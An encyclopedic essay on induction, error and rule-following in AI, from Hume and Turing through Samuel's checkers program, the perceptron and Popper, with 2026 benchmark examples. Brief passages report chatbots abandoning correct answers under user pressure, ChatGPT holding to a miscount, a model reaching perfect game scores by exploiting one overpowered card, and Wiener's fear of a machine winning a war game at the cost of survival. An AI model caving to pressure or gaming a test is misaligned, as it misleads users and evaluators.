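# Can machines learn from mistakes and follow rules? Induction, error and rule-following in the philosophy of AI

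## What the claim says and what it could mean

People have said since the first computers that a machine cannot learn from its mistakes or adopt rules that its makers did not build into it, and this is a standard objection in the philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI). In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing listed learning from experience and making mistakes among the things that machines supposedly can never do. The objection rests on three problems that philosophers first raised about people: what justifies induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones; what makes something a mistake; and what separates following a rule from merely behaving as it requires.

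Suppose a company writes its dates with the day first. On Monday an employee asks a chatbot to date a letter 4 March, and the chatbot writes 3/4. The employee objects, and the chatbot apologises and writes 4/3. On Tuesday the employee opens a new conversation, asks for another letter and gets the month first again. Chauhan makes this familiar complaint in *I kept correcting AI until I realised what was actually broken*, describing a correction one day and the exact same mistake the next. Did the chatbot fail to learn, or was it never able to? Did it make a mistake at all? And if it had written the date correctly on Tuesday, what would it have learned?

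### Programs, weights and context

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out. In older kinds of software, a programmer writes the rule for dates in a line of the program, and anyone who wants a different rule edits that line. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have no such line. Their programmers write one program that predicts the next word of a text using billions of numbers, called weights, and a second program, the training procedure, that sets those numbers.

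In training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. The training procedure then computes a penalty, usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that did come next. The penalty is about 1.39 when *p* is 0.25, about 0.69 when *p* is 0.5, and zero when *p* is 1. The procedure shifts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. The training objective is the quantity that training pushes up or down. Companies add later stages with other objectives, such as people's ratings of answers, but those stages also adjust the weights.

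Error therefore has a technical meaning in this field. Alexander Campolo, in *Why We Should Take Errors Seriously in the Age of AI*, traces how machine learning researchers came to treat it as something to reduce step by step, and he points out that every text ChatGPT produces results from gradually correcting errors in predicting words. The people who make the claim mostly have in mind what happens after training, since it would be plainly false if it were about training itself.

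After a company releases a model, it usually doesn't change the weights, and all users' conversations run on the same ones. Conversations differ in their context, which is the text the model is given when it answers, including instructions and earlier turns. On Monday, the employee's objection became part of the context and affected the next answer, but the weights stayed the same. Tuesday's conversation began without the objection, so the same weights, given much the same request, produced much the same answer.

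The company could change the weights by training the model further on exchanges like Monday's, which would alter it for everybody. Or someone could change the context through ChatGPT's saved memories and custom instructions, which enter a new chat unless the user keeps them out, as the presenter did for the tests in TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026). With a note about dates in place, Tuesday's exchange may well go right even though no weight has changed. Is that learning? *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) defines continual learning as the ability to improve through sequential experience, which leaves open whether the improvement is in the weights or in a page of notes.

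### Four readings of the claim

Many people who make the claim mean that, in their experience, today's AI products repeat their errors and resist correction. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes one experiment that bears directly on this practical reading. The research organisation gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the rulebook of Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game, and had them play it 30 times. It told them to aim for the best score on the final fifth of the playthroughs and encouraged them to take notes. Scores did not improve and stayed far below the 20 out of 21 objectives that an expert human achieves. The Claude and GPT models kept losing about 2.1 cards a round to the game's main form of damage, compared with 0.6 for the expert and 3.5 for random play.

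That finding was out of date before the year ended. Benjamin Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, identifies Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially on the same game over ten playthroughs. The test measures improvement through repeated attempts and note-taking, as Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* explains, so the models are learning through their context.

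The part of the claim about new rules has become outdated even faster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* remarks that ordinary children with no skill at chess would beat Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, at an unfamiliar variant of the game, and that the Go program AlphaGo could not take the rules of Go in plain English and write a program to play it. Both remarks were fair about those machines. But Epoch AI gave the models it tested a rulebook, and it estimates that even those that failed to improve probably did better on their first playthroughs than many inexperienced people would.

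Correction within a conversation is messier because a chatbot can reject a valid correction or accept a false one. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video in which ChatGPT's voice mode miscounts the letter e in a word and sticks to its count when the user objects. An OpenAI employee said that the mode was running an older model. *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises an experiment from UNESCO and University College London in which researchers disputed answers that fifteen models had got right. Every model eventually adopted errors from the user, though not necessarily on every question. A system that gives way whenever somebody objects has not learned from a mistake, because its original answer may have been right.

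In ordinary use, correction seems to help more often than not. Illingworth (2026), in *I Scold My AI. I Would Fail A Student For That*, reports a Stanford analysis of 249,834 conversations in which about half ran into some friction and challenging the model's reasoning was productive 81.5% of the time. Parvez (2026), in *The biggest limitations of ChatGPT*, lists losing track of instructions in long conversations among these limitations, so a model can stop following a rule that is still in its context. On the practical reading, the claim is a matter of degree, and any verdict should state when it was made.

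Other people mean a claim that no test score could refute. They argue that a computer carries out a program somebody else wrote, so its rules are fixed and it cannot change them. The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine* bluntly states that a computer does "whatever we know how to order it to do" and has never done more. On this logical reading, a correct date on Tuesday would prove nothing, because somebody must have ordered that too.

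Only an argument about what "rule" means is relevant here. A short program could count how often users have asked for each date order and print whichever order has more votes. The way it writes dates can change even though its instructions never do, and the programmer need not know in advance which order it will print. A defender of the claim can answer that the machine's real rule was "go with the majority" all along. That may be right, but the same description could fit an employee who switches to the company's date order, so the defender has to show that people change their rules in some deeper sense than this.

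On the conceptual reading, the chatbot's behaviour does change, but none of it counts as a mistake or as following a rule. Behaviour is rule-conforming when it fits a rule, whatever the cause, as a falling stone fits the law of gravity. Rule-following means acting on a rule, so that the rule guides the act and one can judge the act by it. Only rule-following allows for mistakes, such as an employee getting the date wrong.

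René Descartes drew a similar line in 1637. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he wrote that machines might do some things better than people, but their failures at other things would reveal that they "did not act from knowledge". The linguist Noam Chomsky and his co-authors gave error a larger role in a 2023 essay, which ZNetwork carries as *The False Promise of ChatGPT*. "To be right, it must be possible to be wrong," they wrote, and described human thought as a process of conjecture and error correction that machine-learning programs lack.

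Tuesday's 3/4 is wrong by the company's convention, but it may have been a good answer by the training objective, since plenty of text puts the month first. The convention and the objective are both standards of correctness, something to measure an output against. A philosopher who holds the conceptual reading will say that people supply all such standards and the chatbot has none of its own. More tests will not change that philosopher's mind, but an account of what mistakes and rules are might.

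Vázquez Hernández (2020), in *Wittgenstein and the Concept of Learning in Artificial Intelligence*, partly defends the claim that machines can learn from mistakes. He takes learning to be a "family resemblance" concept, Ludwig Wittgenstein's term for a word whose uses overlap without all sharing any one feature. He argues that human learning and machine learning both belong to the family, and that calling what a machine does "learning" does not credit it with a mind. If he is right, it is correct to say that machines learn, but this does not settle whether a machine can make a mistake of its own.

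The epistemic reading is about whether an observer can tell which rule the chatbot has learned, if its behaviour has changed. The correction from 3/4 to 4/3 fits both "put the day first" and "put the larger number first". A letter dated 2 May would distinguish the two, because the first rule gives 2/5 and the second gives 5/2, but it would not rule out "put the day first until the end of the year". Many different rules fit any finite set of cases, which is called underdetermination.

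This difficulty arises in practice. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score in more than half of its attempts at Earthborne Rangers by exploiting one overpowered card, which the organisation then banned. The scores alone could not show whether the model had mastered the game or only found the card. Tests on well-chosen new cases and inspection of the weights both bear on the epistemic reading. Defenders of that reading say that such evidence never narrows the possibilities to a single rule, and their opponents ask why knowledge should require excluding every rival that anyone could invent.

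### Hume's problem of induction

Suppose the chatbot then puts the day first on Tuesday and on every working day for a month. Is the employee entitled to trust it with the next letter? The Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what entitles anyone to infer from observed cases to unobserved ones in *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He gave a shorter version in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, part of his *Enquiry* of 1748, with bread as the example. Bread has nourished people so far, and they expect the next loaf to nourish them too. But the past cases don't guarantee the next one, so the inference needs something more to connect them.

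Leah Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, reconstructs the argument in eight premises, which come down to this:

1. Every argument is either demonstrative, using reason alone, or probable, drawing on experience.
2. The step from past loaves to the next one presupposes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Henderson calls this the Uniformity Principle.
3. A demonstrative argument proves only what nobody can deny without contradiction. One can deny the Uniformity Principle without contradiction, so no demonstrative argument proves it.
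4. Any probable argument for the principle presupposes the principle, and an argument may not presuppose what it sets out to prove. So no probable argument supports it either.
5. Hence there is no argument for the principle, and no chain of reasoning leads from the past loaves to the next one.
6. If an inference without such a chain of reasoning is unjustified, this inference is unjustified.

To support the third step, Hume asks the reader to imagine something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt or feels like fire. This is strange but not contradictory. The fourth step meets more resistance, because relying on the past has worked very well. But that success is one more record of past cases, and expecting it to continue assumes the uniformity in dispute, which Hume calls "going in a circle". Saying that bread contains some hidden power to nourish doesn't help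 either. Hume asks why the same power should accompany the same look and feel next time, and any answer from experience raises the same question. A company that has checked its chatbot on ten thousand dates faces the same problem with the next one.

Philosophers disagree most about what follows from the argument. Henderson notes that some commentators think Hume stops at the fifth step, which is about how minds work and not about justification. Immanuel Kant rejected the third step because he held that reason can establish some truths about the world that can be denied without contradiction. Others try to prove only that the conclusion is probable, which is the strategy closest to the mathematics of machine learning.

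None of this applies only to machines. Hume observes that infants and even "brute beasts" improve by experience, and that a child who has touched a candle flame avoids the next candle without working through any argument. He accepted that the child learns, but attributed the learning to custom or habit rather than reasoning. After seeing two things together often enough, the mind passes from one to the other, which is also a fair description of what training does to a model's weights. If Hume's argument ruled out a chatbot learning from Monday's correction, it would also rule out the child learning from the candle.

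Hume also assumes that one knows what the pattern was when he asks whether one may extend it. He comes close to questioning this assumption when he remarks that nothing is so alike as eggs, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same. Only some likenesses count. Even if nature were perfectly uniform and the company kept its convention for ever, Monday's correction would fit "day first" and "larger number first" equally well. Conversely, an engineer might know for certain that the chatbot had been putting the day first and still face Hume's question about Wednesday. The rule-following question is about which pattern it was, and it can arise even when nobody is predicting anything. Saul Kripke later gave this question its best-known form. He invented "quus", an operation that agrees with addition on every sum a person has done so far, and asked which of the two the person had been doing all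 along.

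## Turing's replies and the first learning programs, 1947–1962

Three years before he published his list of things machines supposedly can never do, Turing argued that an intelligent machine would have to be able to make mistakes. The argument comes at the end of *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, a talk to the London Mathematical Society about a computer he was designing for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. *The Essential Turing* (2004), edited by the philosopher Jack Copeland, reprints the text.

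Logicians had proved that, for some systems of logic, no machine can sort every formula correctly into the provable and the unprovable, so a machine that never gives a wrong answer must sometimes give none. A critic could say that human mathematicians are better off, because they can look for new methods of proof when they get stuck. Turing replied that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent," and asked for "fair play" for the machine. Its designers could let it give occasional wrong answers instead of giving none. Mathematicians also make mistakes when they try new techniques, but people readily forgive them and give them another chance.

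This reply stops the theorem from separating people and machines, since either can risk an error to avoid getting stuck. But a machine that answers at random is fallible too, so fallibility is not enough for intelligence. Turing said he wanted a machine that could learn from experience. A computer stores its program in the same way as its data, so one program can change another, an idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* traces to his work of 1936. Turing imagined a machine that had rewritten its instructions beyond recognition and was still doing worthwhile calculations, like a pupil who had learned much from a teacher and added much more. He admitted that the ability to alter instructions does not achieve much by itself. The machine would also need contact with people, so that it could "adapt itself to their standards".

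### The list of disabilities

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. He devoted nearly half of the paper to answering objections. Some objectors grant that machines can do many things but insist that nobody will ever make one do X. Turing's examples of X include falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, making mistakes and learning from experience.

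Turing noticed that people usually offer no support for such statements, and he suggested that they reach them by induction. They have seen thousands of machines, most of them built for one narrow purpose and useless for anything slightly different, and they conclude that all machines must be like that. Turing also used the word "induction" for a burnt child's avoidance of fire, much as Hume had. But he thought the induction about machines was a poor one, and he compared it to that of most English children, who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He attributed many of the limitations of the machines people knew to their very small storage.

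The statistician I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaker like Turing, made a similar diagnosis twelve years later. Good (1962) recalled a cliché of computing symposia, that a computer merely carries out its program unless it breaks down. He thought the cliché was becoming less convincing now that computers played checkers and proved elementary theorems.

Turing's diagnosis shows that the failures of existing machines are weak evidence about all possible machines. It doesn't show that machines can learn, because a hasty induction can still reach a true conclusion. The same caution applies to the chatbots that failed to improve at Earthborne Rangers in 2026, since newer models did improve a few months later.

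### Two kinds of error

Turing found the complaint that machines cannot make mistakes curious, and asked whether they were any the worse for it. He then interpreted it more sympathetically, as a claim that a machine's perfect arithmetic would give it away in the imitation game. He replied that a well-programmed machine would make mistakes on purpose. Near the start of "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", a player takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and answers 105621, which is 100 too low, but Turing doesn't comment on the error.

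Turing thought the complaint that machines cannot make mistakes came from confusing errors of functioning with errors of conclusion. An error of functioning is a mechanical or electrical fault that makes a machine behave otherwise than its designers intended. The abstract machines that philosophers like to discuss are mathematical fictions that by definition never break down, so in this sense they never make mistakes. An error of conclusion is a false output from a machine whose output has a meaning. A machine that does nothing but type "0 = 1" makes errors of conclusion even if every part of it works perfectly, and any machine that draws conclusions by induction will occasionally make them too.

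Nothing had broken when the chatbot wrote 3/4 on Tuesday, so it made no error of functioning. Whether it made an error of conclusion depends on what 3/4 means. People in the employee's company read it as 3 April, which is the wrong date for the letter, but an American would read it as 4 March, which is right.

Turing wrote that errors of conclusion can arise only "when some meaning is attached" to the output, but he did not say who has to attach it. He thereby refuted the view that a machine in working order cannot produce a falsehood. A philosopher who holds the conceptual reading of the claim can accept all of this and add that people always supply both the meaning and the design that makes something a fault.

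### How a machine's rules can change

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned and never finished, "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". The logical reading derives from this sentence. Turing answered that machines often surprised him, because he hurriedly worked out what they would do and got it wrong. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to assume that anyone who grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once. If that were true, working out the consequences would be pointless. A programmer who knows every instruction in a program may still not know what it will do.

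Turing himself raised a harder version of the objection in the last section of the paper. A machine's operating rules should describe completely how it will react, whatever has happened to it before. They therefore already cover everything it will do after any amount of teaching and never change, so it seems that the machine cannot learn new rules. Turing agreed that the complete rules never change. The rules that change in learning, he wrote, are "of a rather less pretentious kind, claiming only an ephemeral validity", and he suggested the Constitution of the United States as a parallel.

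Turing did not explain the comparison, but he presumably meant that Congress passes and repeals laws while the Constitution stays in place and determines how it may do so. A machine's fixed rules likewise govern how its temporary rules change. This follows from his premise, since a complete description of how the machine reacts must include how it reacts to teaching. The parallel is imperfect because the Constitution also contains a procedure for amending itself. A machine's complete rules cannot change in that way, because the complete description would already include any such change.

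Let *s* be everything in the machine's store, *x* an input, and *F* the complete rules, which take *s* and *x* and produce an output and a new *s*. *F* never changes, but *s* does, and the way the machine writes a date depends on both. Suppose the vote-counting program for dates has three votes in its store for putting the day first and five for the month. It prints 4 March as 3/4. After three more votes for the day, the count is six to five and it prints 4/3.

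Turing's discussion of another objection, the argument from informality of behaviour, shows why it is risky to defend the logical reading by saying that *F* contains the machine's only real rules. According to this argument, a person who lived by a complete set of rules would be no better than a machine, but no complete set exists, so people are not machines. The conclusion does not follow, because there might also be machines without such rules. Turing suspected that the argument seems plausible because people confuse rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct are precepts such as "Stop if you see red lights", which a person can act on and be conscious of. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature that apply to a human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak".

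People plainly lack complete rules of conduct, but they may well have complete laws of behaviour. Turing saw no circumstances in which scientists could say they had searched enough to conclude that there were no such laws. He illustrated this with a small program he had put on the computer at Manchester University. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the next one, even though the program followed a complete rule. If the employee in the example also has complete laws of behaviour, those laws are as fixed as *F* and cover everything the employee will do after any correction. An argument that fixed rules make learning impossible would then apply to the employee too.

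So Turing's reply defeats the argument from fixed rules unless the argument's defenders can show that people have no such laws. But it doesn't establish that any of the machine's rules are rules of conduct. *F* is clearly a law of behaviour. The temporary rule for dates might be something the program acts on, or only an observer's description of what the program currently does, and the notation doesn't show which.

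### Teaching by reward and by instruction

Turing proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly through signals he called rewards and punishments. He defined a punishment as a signal that makes whatever the machine did just before it less likely to happen again, and a reward as one that makes it more likely. Neither definition, he pointed out, assumes the machine feels anything. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

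Turing also saw a limit to teaching by reward and punishment. A teacher who can only reward or punish conveys at most one bit of information each time. That is enough to settle whether the day or the month comes first in a date, but a child who had to discover a whole poem by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would be hit many times. The machine therefore needed another channel for receiving orders, in a symbolic language. If it stored the facts that the teacher says "Do your homework now" and that everything the teacher says is true, it could infer the instruction to do its homework, and it would be built to start when it did so.

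Turing expected the teacher to know little about what was going on inside the machine. He also expected learned behaviour to be somewhat unreliable, because a process certain to give the same result could never be unlearned. A machine that can correct its errors must therefore also be able to lose a correct habit, and its users may suffer as a result.

### Mays's objection

In *Can Machines Think?* (1952), W. Mays, a philosopher at Turing's university, Manchester, objected to Turing's vocabulary. Mays distinguished a physical language, with words for valves, circuits and programs, from a psychological language, with words for feeling, willing and deciding. He argued that a description of a mechanism should keep to the physical language. Turing had written of machines that make decisions, receive rewards and punishments, and deliberately introduce mistakes. Mays complained that Turing had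 redefined none of these words, though he had redefined "thinking", and asked whether punishing the machine amounted to more than switching off its power supply.

Mays also objected that the machine depended on human work. When Turing spoke of a machine mimicking a person who calculates, Mays pointed out that somebody had to ask the person how to do the sum, translate the answer into code and put the code into the machine. Another machine might do these jobs, but somebody had to program that one too, and eventually that somebody would be a human being. Mays compared the computer to a pianola, a mechanical piano that plays from a roll of punched paper, and quoted the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had written that the designer and the operator must do "all the thinking" beforehand.

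Mays was wrong about rewards and punishments, because Turing had defined them by their effect on what the machine does next, which doesn't require it to have feelings. Mays had a stronger case about "mistake", because Turing's definition of an error of conclusion relies on meaning. Mays argued that the symbols in a calculating machine are "a meaningless array of marks" until an intelligence interprets them, and Turing gave no physical definition of meaning.

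Mays also insisted that how a machine reaches a result matters as much as the result. Someone who picks the winner of a horse race by sticking a pin in the newspaper has not exercised judgement. This is a fair warning about tests that measure only outputs, and it applies to a chatbot that gets Tuesday's date right by luck.

The regress to a human programmer shows only that somebody wrote the first program. It doesn't show that this person did all the thinking that came later, any more than a teacher does all the thinking of a former pupil. Turing had asked whether anyone could be certain that their original work was not the growth of a seed planted by teaching. Mays quoted part of Turing's list of things machines supposedly can't do, but stopped before "learn from experience". A pianola never changes its roll after a wrong note, so the comparison with a pianola doesn't address whether machines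 can learn.

### Samuel's checkers program

By the end of the 1950s, one machine did change after its errors. In 1955 Arthur Samuel of IBM finished a checkers program that could learn, and he showed it on television in February 1956. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that a computer could learn to play better than the person who had programmed it after only eight or ten hours of play.

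The program could not examine every possible game, since that would have involved about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves. It looked a few moves ahead and gave each position it reached a score:

score = *c*₁*t*₁ + *c*₂*t*₂ + … + *c*₁₆*t*₁₆ + piece advantage

Each *t* compares the two sides on one feature of the position, such as how freely their pieces can move, and each *c* is that feature's weight. The program chose its best move by working backwards from the scores, on the assumption that its opponent would always make the move that was worst for the program.

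After each move, the program compared the score it had stored for an earlier position with the score it now got by looking ahead. Samuel called the difference delta. Suppose the stored score was 10 and looking ahead gives 18. Delta is +8, so the stored score was probably too low, and the features that had pushed it up should have had more weight. The program kept a running record of how often the sign of each feature's contribution agreed with the sign of delta. It used this record to reset the weights, and could change a weight from positive to negative. When a feature repeatedly ranked last in the record, the program moved it to the bottom of a reserve list of 22 features and replaced it with the one at the top.

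In games against itself, the program played both sides, called Alpha and Beta. Alpha revised its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights throughout the game. If Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost, it got a black mark, and after about three black marks the program changed Alpha's weights drastically, in case they had reached a point where small changes no longer helped.

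In a first series of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. It played extremely badly in the first seven, but by the end it was approaching the level of a better-than-average player. Some fairly good amateurs who played it between the fifteenth and twenty-first games called it "tricky but beatable". After the series it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner, and its weights had kept fluctuating sharply, partly because the opponent's bad moves misled it. Samuel changed the procedure, and in the next 28 games Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six, with much steadier weights. In a follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel conceded that the much-improved program could not yet outplay masters of the game.

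This is learning from mistakes in a fairly strong sense. The program detected a discrepancy in its own evaluation, without anybody pointing it out, and corrected for it. In Turing's terms, the score of 10 was not an error of functioning, because the machine had computed it exactly as its program required.

Samuel's program corrected its scoring formula using look-ahead scores that came from the same formula, so it was unclear why those scores should be more accurate. Samuel argued that a rough formula does less harm the further ahead the program looks, but he admitted in a footnote that this reasoning contained a logical fallacy. The program could have made its scores agree perfectly by keeping only features that never change, such as the number of squares on the board, and it would then have played terribly. He prevented this by making it count the piece advantage with a weight it could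 not alter. He noted that if he had reversed the sign of that term, the program would have learned to play "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and would have kept improving at it.

So the program detected its errors, but Samuel decided what counted as an error. A defender of the conceptual reading can take this as confirmation, although a child who learns checkers doesn't invent the aim of the game either.

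### Wiener and Samuel

The mathematician Norbert Wiener thought such programs refuted the old saying that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put in. His *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". Checkers programs could beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours, and people who played against them found originality in their tactics and even in the weights they gave to different features. Wiener distinguished a machine that plays by a rigid policy from one that revises its policy based on past games, and he saw no specific limit to how many further levels of revision engineers could add.

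This worried Wiener. He thought programmers would lose track of how a machine reached its conclusions, and that it might act faster than they could understand it. He imagined a learning machine that trained for war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

Samuel disagreed with Wiener in *Science* in September 1960, even though his own program was some of the best evidence for Wiener's view. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* includes extracts from his reply. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

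Much of this dispute disappears once one separates *F* from *s*. Samuel was talking about the learning procedure and the aim of the game, which he had written himself, while Wiener was talking about the weights, which nobody had chosen and which Samuel could not have listed in advance. They can both be right about the checkers program. The remaining question is whether a programmer has put in everything that follows from what he put in. If so, Euclid put every theorem of his geometry into his axioms and later geometers found nothing new, which is the assumption Turing had complained of. Samuel's last resort was to argue that anyone who denies his view must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and human action is as mechanical as the machine's. Turing would not have objected much to the second option, at least as far as the mechanism goes.

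### McCarthy's advice taker

In a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), Samuel gave another reason for his later dissatisfaction with his program. He observed that people learn from their own experience, by watching experts and by having experts explain their thinking. His program had never been given any explanations, which he now considered a grievous omission. He wrote that its improvement was more a triumph of brute speed than a sign of merit in the method.

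In *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed the advice taker, a program that would learn from being told things. It would store what it knew as sentences in a formal language, deduce consequences from them and act on some of its conclusions. In his main example, a person sitting at a desk at home has a car there and wants to get to the airport. The program should deduce from these facts, and from general statements about walking and driving, that the person should first walk to the car.

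McCarthy hoped that anyone could improve the program's behaviour by adding a sentence, with little or no knowledge of how it worked inside. This was much like Turing's homework example. To change how the advice taker dated letters, the employee would only have to tell it that the company puts the day first, without rewards or repeated trials. The rules of deduction would be fixed and the stored sentences temporary.

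The advice taker was a proposal, however, and it took the hard part for granted. The program would need a great many sentences about ordinary life before one more could have the right effect, and it would need to find the relevant ones quickly. It would also draw conclusions from bad advice as readily as from good. Samuel's program could detect that one of its judgements was inaccurate, but the advice taker, as McCarthy described it, depended on someone telling it the right things.

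### The perceptron

Other researchers wanted machines to learn rules from examples without anyone stating the rules. In a 1948 report, Turing had described networks of simple artificial neurons that a trainer could organise by enabling some connections and disabling others. Copeland writes in his introduction to the report in *The Essential Turing* that Turing worked on these networks only with pencil and paper. In 1954 Wesley Clark and Belmont Farley ran the first computer simulations of neural networks, with at most 128 neurons, and trained them to recognise simple patterns. The connections in these networks had adjustable strengths, or weights.

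Frank Rosenblatt developed this approach into the perceptron, which he described in the *Psychological Review* in 1958. He also had a physical version, the Mark 1, built at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo. A photograph in Burck's *Will the Computer Outwit Man?* (1964) shows a man adjusting the random wiring between its light sensors and the next layer of units. Burck still maintained in the article that a computer's conclusions are the logical consequences of the data and program that people feed into it.

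The simplest perceptron, in the form that textbooks now use, sorts cases into two classes, + and −. Each case is a list of numbers, and the perceptron has one weight for each number. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. It answers + if the total is above zero and − if it is below. A total of exactly zero counts as a mistake. The perceptron changes its weights only after a mistake. It adds each number to its weight if the right answer was +, and subtracts it if the right answer was −.

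Suppose there are two cases, (2,1) with the label + and (1,2) with the label −, and the weights start at (0,0).

| Case | Label | Weights before | Total | Result | Weights after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,1) | + | (0,0) | 0 | mistake | (2,1) |
| (1,2) | − | (2,1) | 2 + 2 = 4 | mistake | (1,−1) |
| (2,1) | + | (1,−1) | 2 − 1 = 1 | correct | (1,−1) |
| (1,2) | − | (1,−1) | 1 − 2 = −1 | correct | (1,−1) |

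After two mistakes, the perceptron gets both cases right. In effect, it has learned the rule "answer + if the first number is larger", which nobody wrote into it. A fixed rule determined how each mistake changed the weights.

In 1962 the mathematician Albert Novikoff published a proof that this kind of learning must succeed if the cases, plotted as points, are separable, meaning that some straight line through (0,0) has all the + cases on one side and all the − cases on the other. Let *R* be the distance from (0,0) to the farthest case, and let γ be the largest possible distance between such a line and the case nearest to it. Then the perceptron never makes more than (*R*/γ)² mistakes, however many times it goes through the cases and in whatever order.

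In the example, both arrows have length √5, so *R*² is 5. The best line is the diagonal on which the two numbers are equal. Each case is 1/√2 away from it, so γ² is 1/2 and the bound is 5 ÷ (1/2) = 10. The perceptron made two mistakes, well within the bound.

The proof compares how far the weights have moved in one direction with their total length. Let *u* be the arrow of length 1 at right angles to the best line, pointing towards the + cases. Each correction moves the weights at least γ in the direction of *u*, so after *k* mistakes they have moved at least *k*γ in that direction. On a mistake, the angle between the weights and the correction is at least 90°, so the correction adds at most *R*² to the square of the weights' length. After *k* mistakes the length is therefore at most *R*√*k*. The weights cannot have moved further in one direction than their total length, so *k*γ ≤ *R*√*k*,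 and hence *k* ≤ (*R*/γ)².

The theorem shows that the perceptron learns from its mistakes if the classes are separable. Its weights change only when it gets something wrong, and eventually it stops getting things wrong. No weights can classify (2,1) as + and (4,2) as −, because the total for (4,2) is always twice the total for (2,1), so the two can't have opposite signs. If the perceptron is trained on these two examples, it keeps correcting itself forever and its weights go round in a loop.

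The theorem also takes the labels as given. If someone swapped them, the perceptron would learn the opposite rule just as efficiently. And the theorem covers a new case only if the classes remain separable with the same *R* and γ once that case is added. The two labelled cases in the example don't favour either classification of a new case, (4,5). The weights (3,−2) classify both labelled cases correctly, as (1,−1) do, but they give (4,5) a total of 2 and classify it as +, whereas (1,−1) give it a total of −1 and classify it as −.

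## What examples alone cannot settle: Popper, Goodman, Putnam and Gold, 1955–1967

The perceptron's two labelled cases did not determine how to classify (4,5). Another labelled case could settle that one but would leave others undecided. In the 1950s and 1960s, philosophers and mathematicians worked out how far this difficulty extends and what a learner needs besides examples.

### Popper's induction machine

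In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, first given as a lecture in 1953, the philosopher Karl Popper (1962) agreed with Hume that no argument justifies induction. But he rejected Hume's view that people form their expectations through habit. Habit needs repetition, and no event repeats an earlier one exactly. One event repeats another only for a creature that treats the two as similar, and a spider may not see a repetition where a person does. A learner must therefore be able to group events before it meets its first repetition, so that ability can't come from repetition.

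Popper illustrated this with an experiment on young puppies. Someone held a lighted cigarette near their noses, and they sniffed at it once and ran away. A few days later, just seeing a cigarette or a rolled-up piece of white paper made them sneeze and run away. They had needed only one experience, and they had extended it to paper, which had never harmed them.

According to Popper, learning starts with a guess, which the learner keeps until experience contradicts it. No number of observations can prove general laws such as Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but a single observation of Mercury can contradict them. Earlier guesses shape later ones, and the earliest are inborn. Popper wrote that a newborn baby "expects" to be fed, and that this expectation may be wrong.

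Popper had no doubt that engineers could build an "induction machine" that learns the laws of a simple world, such as a sequence of coloured counters, from repetition. He did not accept this as an objection to his view, because the builders would first have to decide what the machine's world consists of, which things count as similar and what kinds of law it can discover. "The problems of similarity will have been solved for it by its makers," he wrote.

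This description fits the machines in the previous section. Samuel wrote the 38 features that his checkers program could use. Whoever sets up a perceptron chooses which numbers it receives, and the perceptron's design limits it to straight dividing lines. Researchers now call these choices and limits inductive bias, a term for whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over others that fit its data equally well.

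Popper's argument rules out a learner with no inductive bias. It doesn't show that machines can't learn, since he thought that people and puppies also start with expectations they never chose. He thought that Einstein and an amoeba both proceed by trial and error, but that Einstein deliberately looked for errors in his theories and designed severe tests to expose them. By that standard the perceptron is closer to the amoeba, because it corrects itself after a mistake but doesn't select cases on which it is likely to fail.

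### Deutsch and programs that guess

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computation, later used Popper's ideas to criticize most AI research. In a 2012 essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program with every intellectual ability people have, must be possible, because a computer can in principle emulate any physical object, including a brain. But he thought researchers had made no progress towards it. They pictured it as a machine that turns experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas, and Deutsch held that no ideas arise that way.

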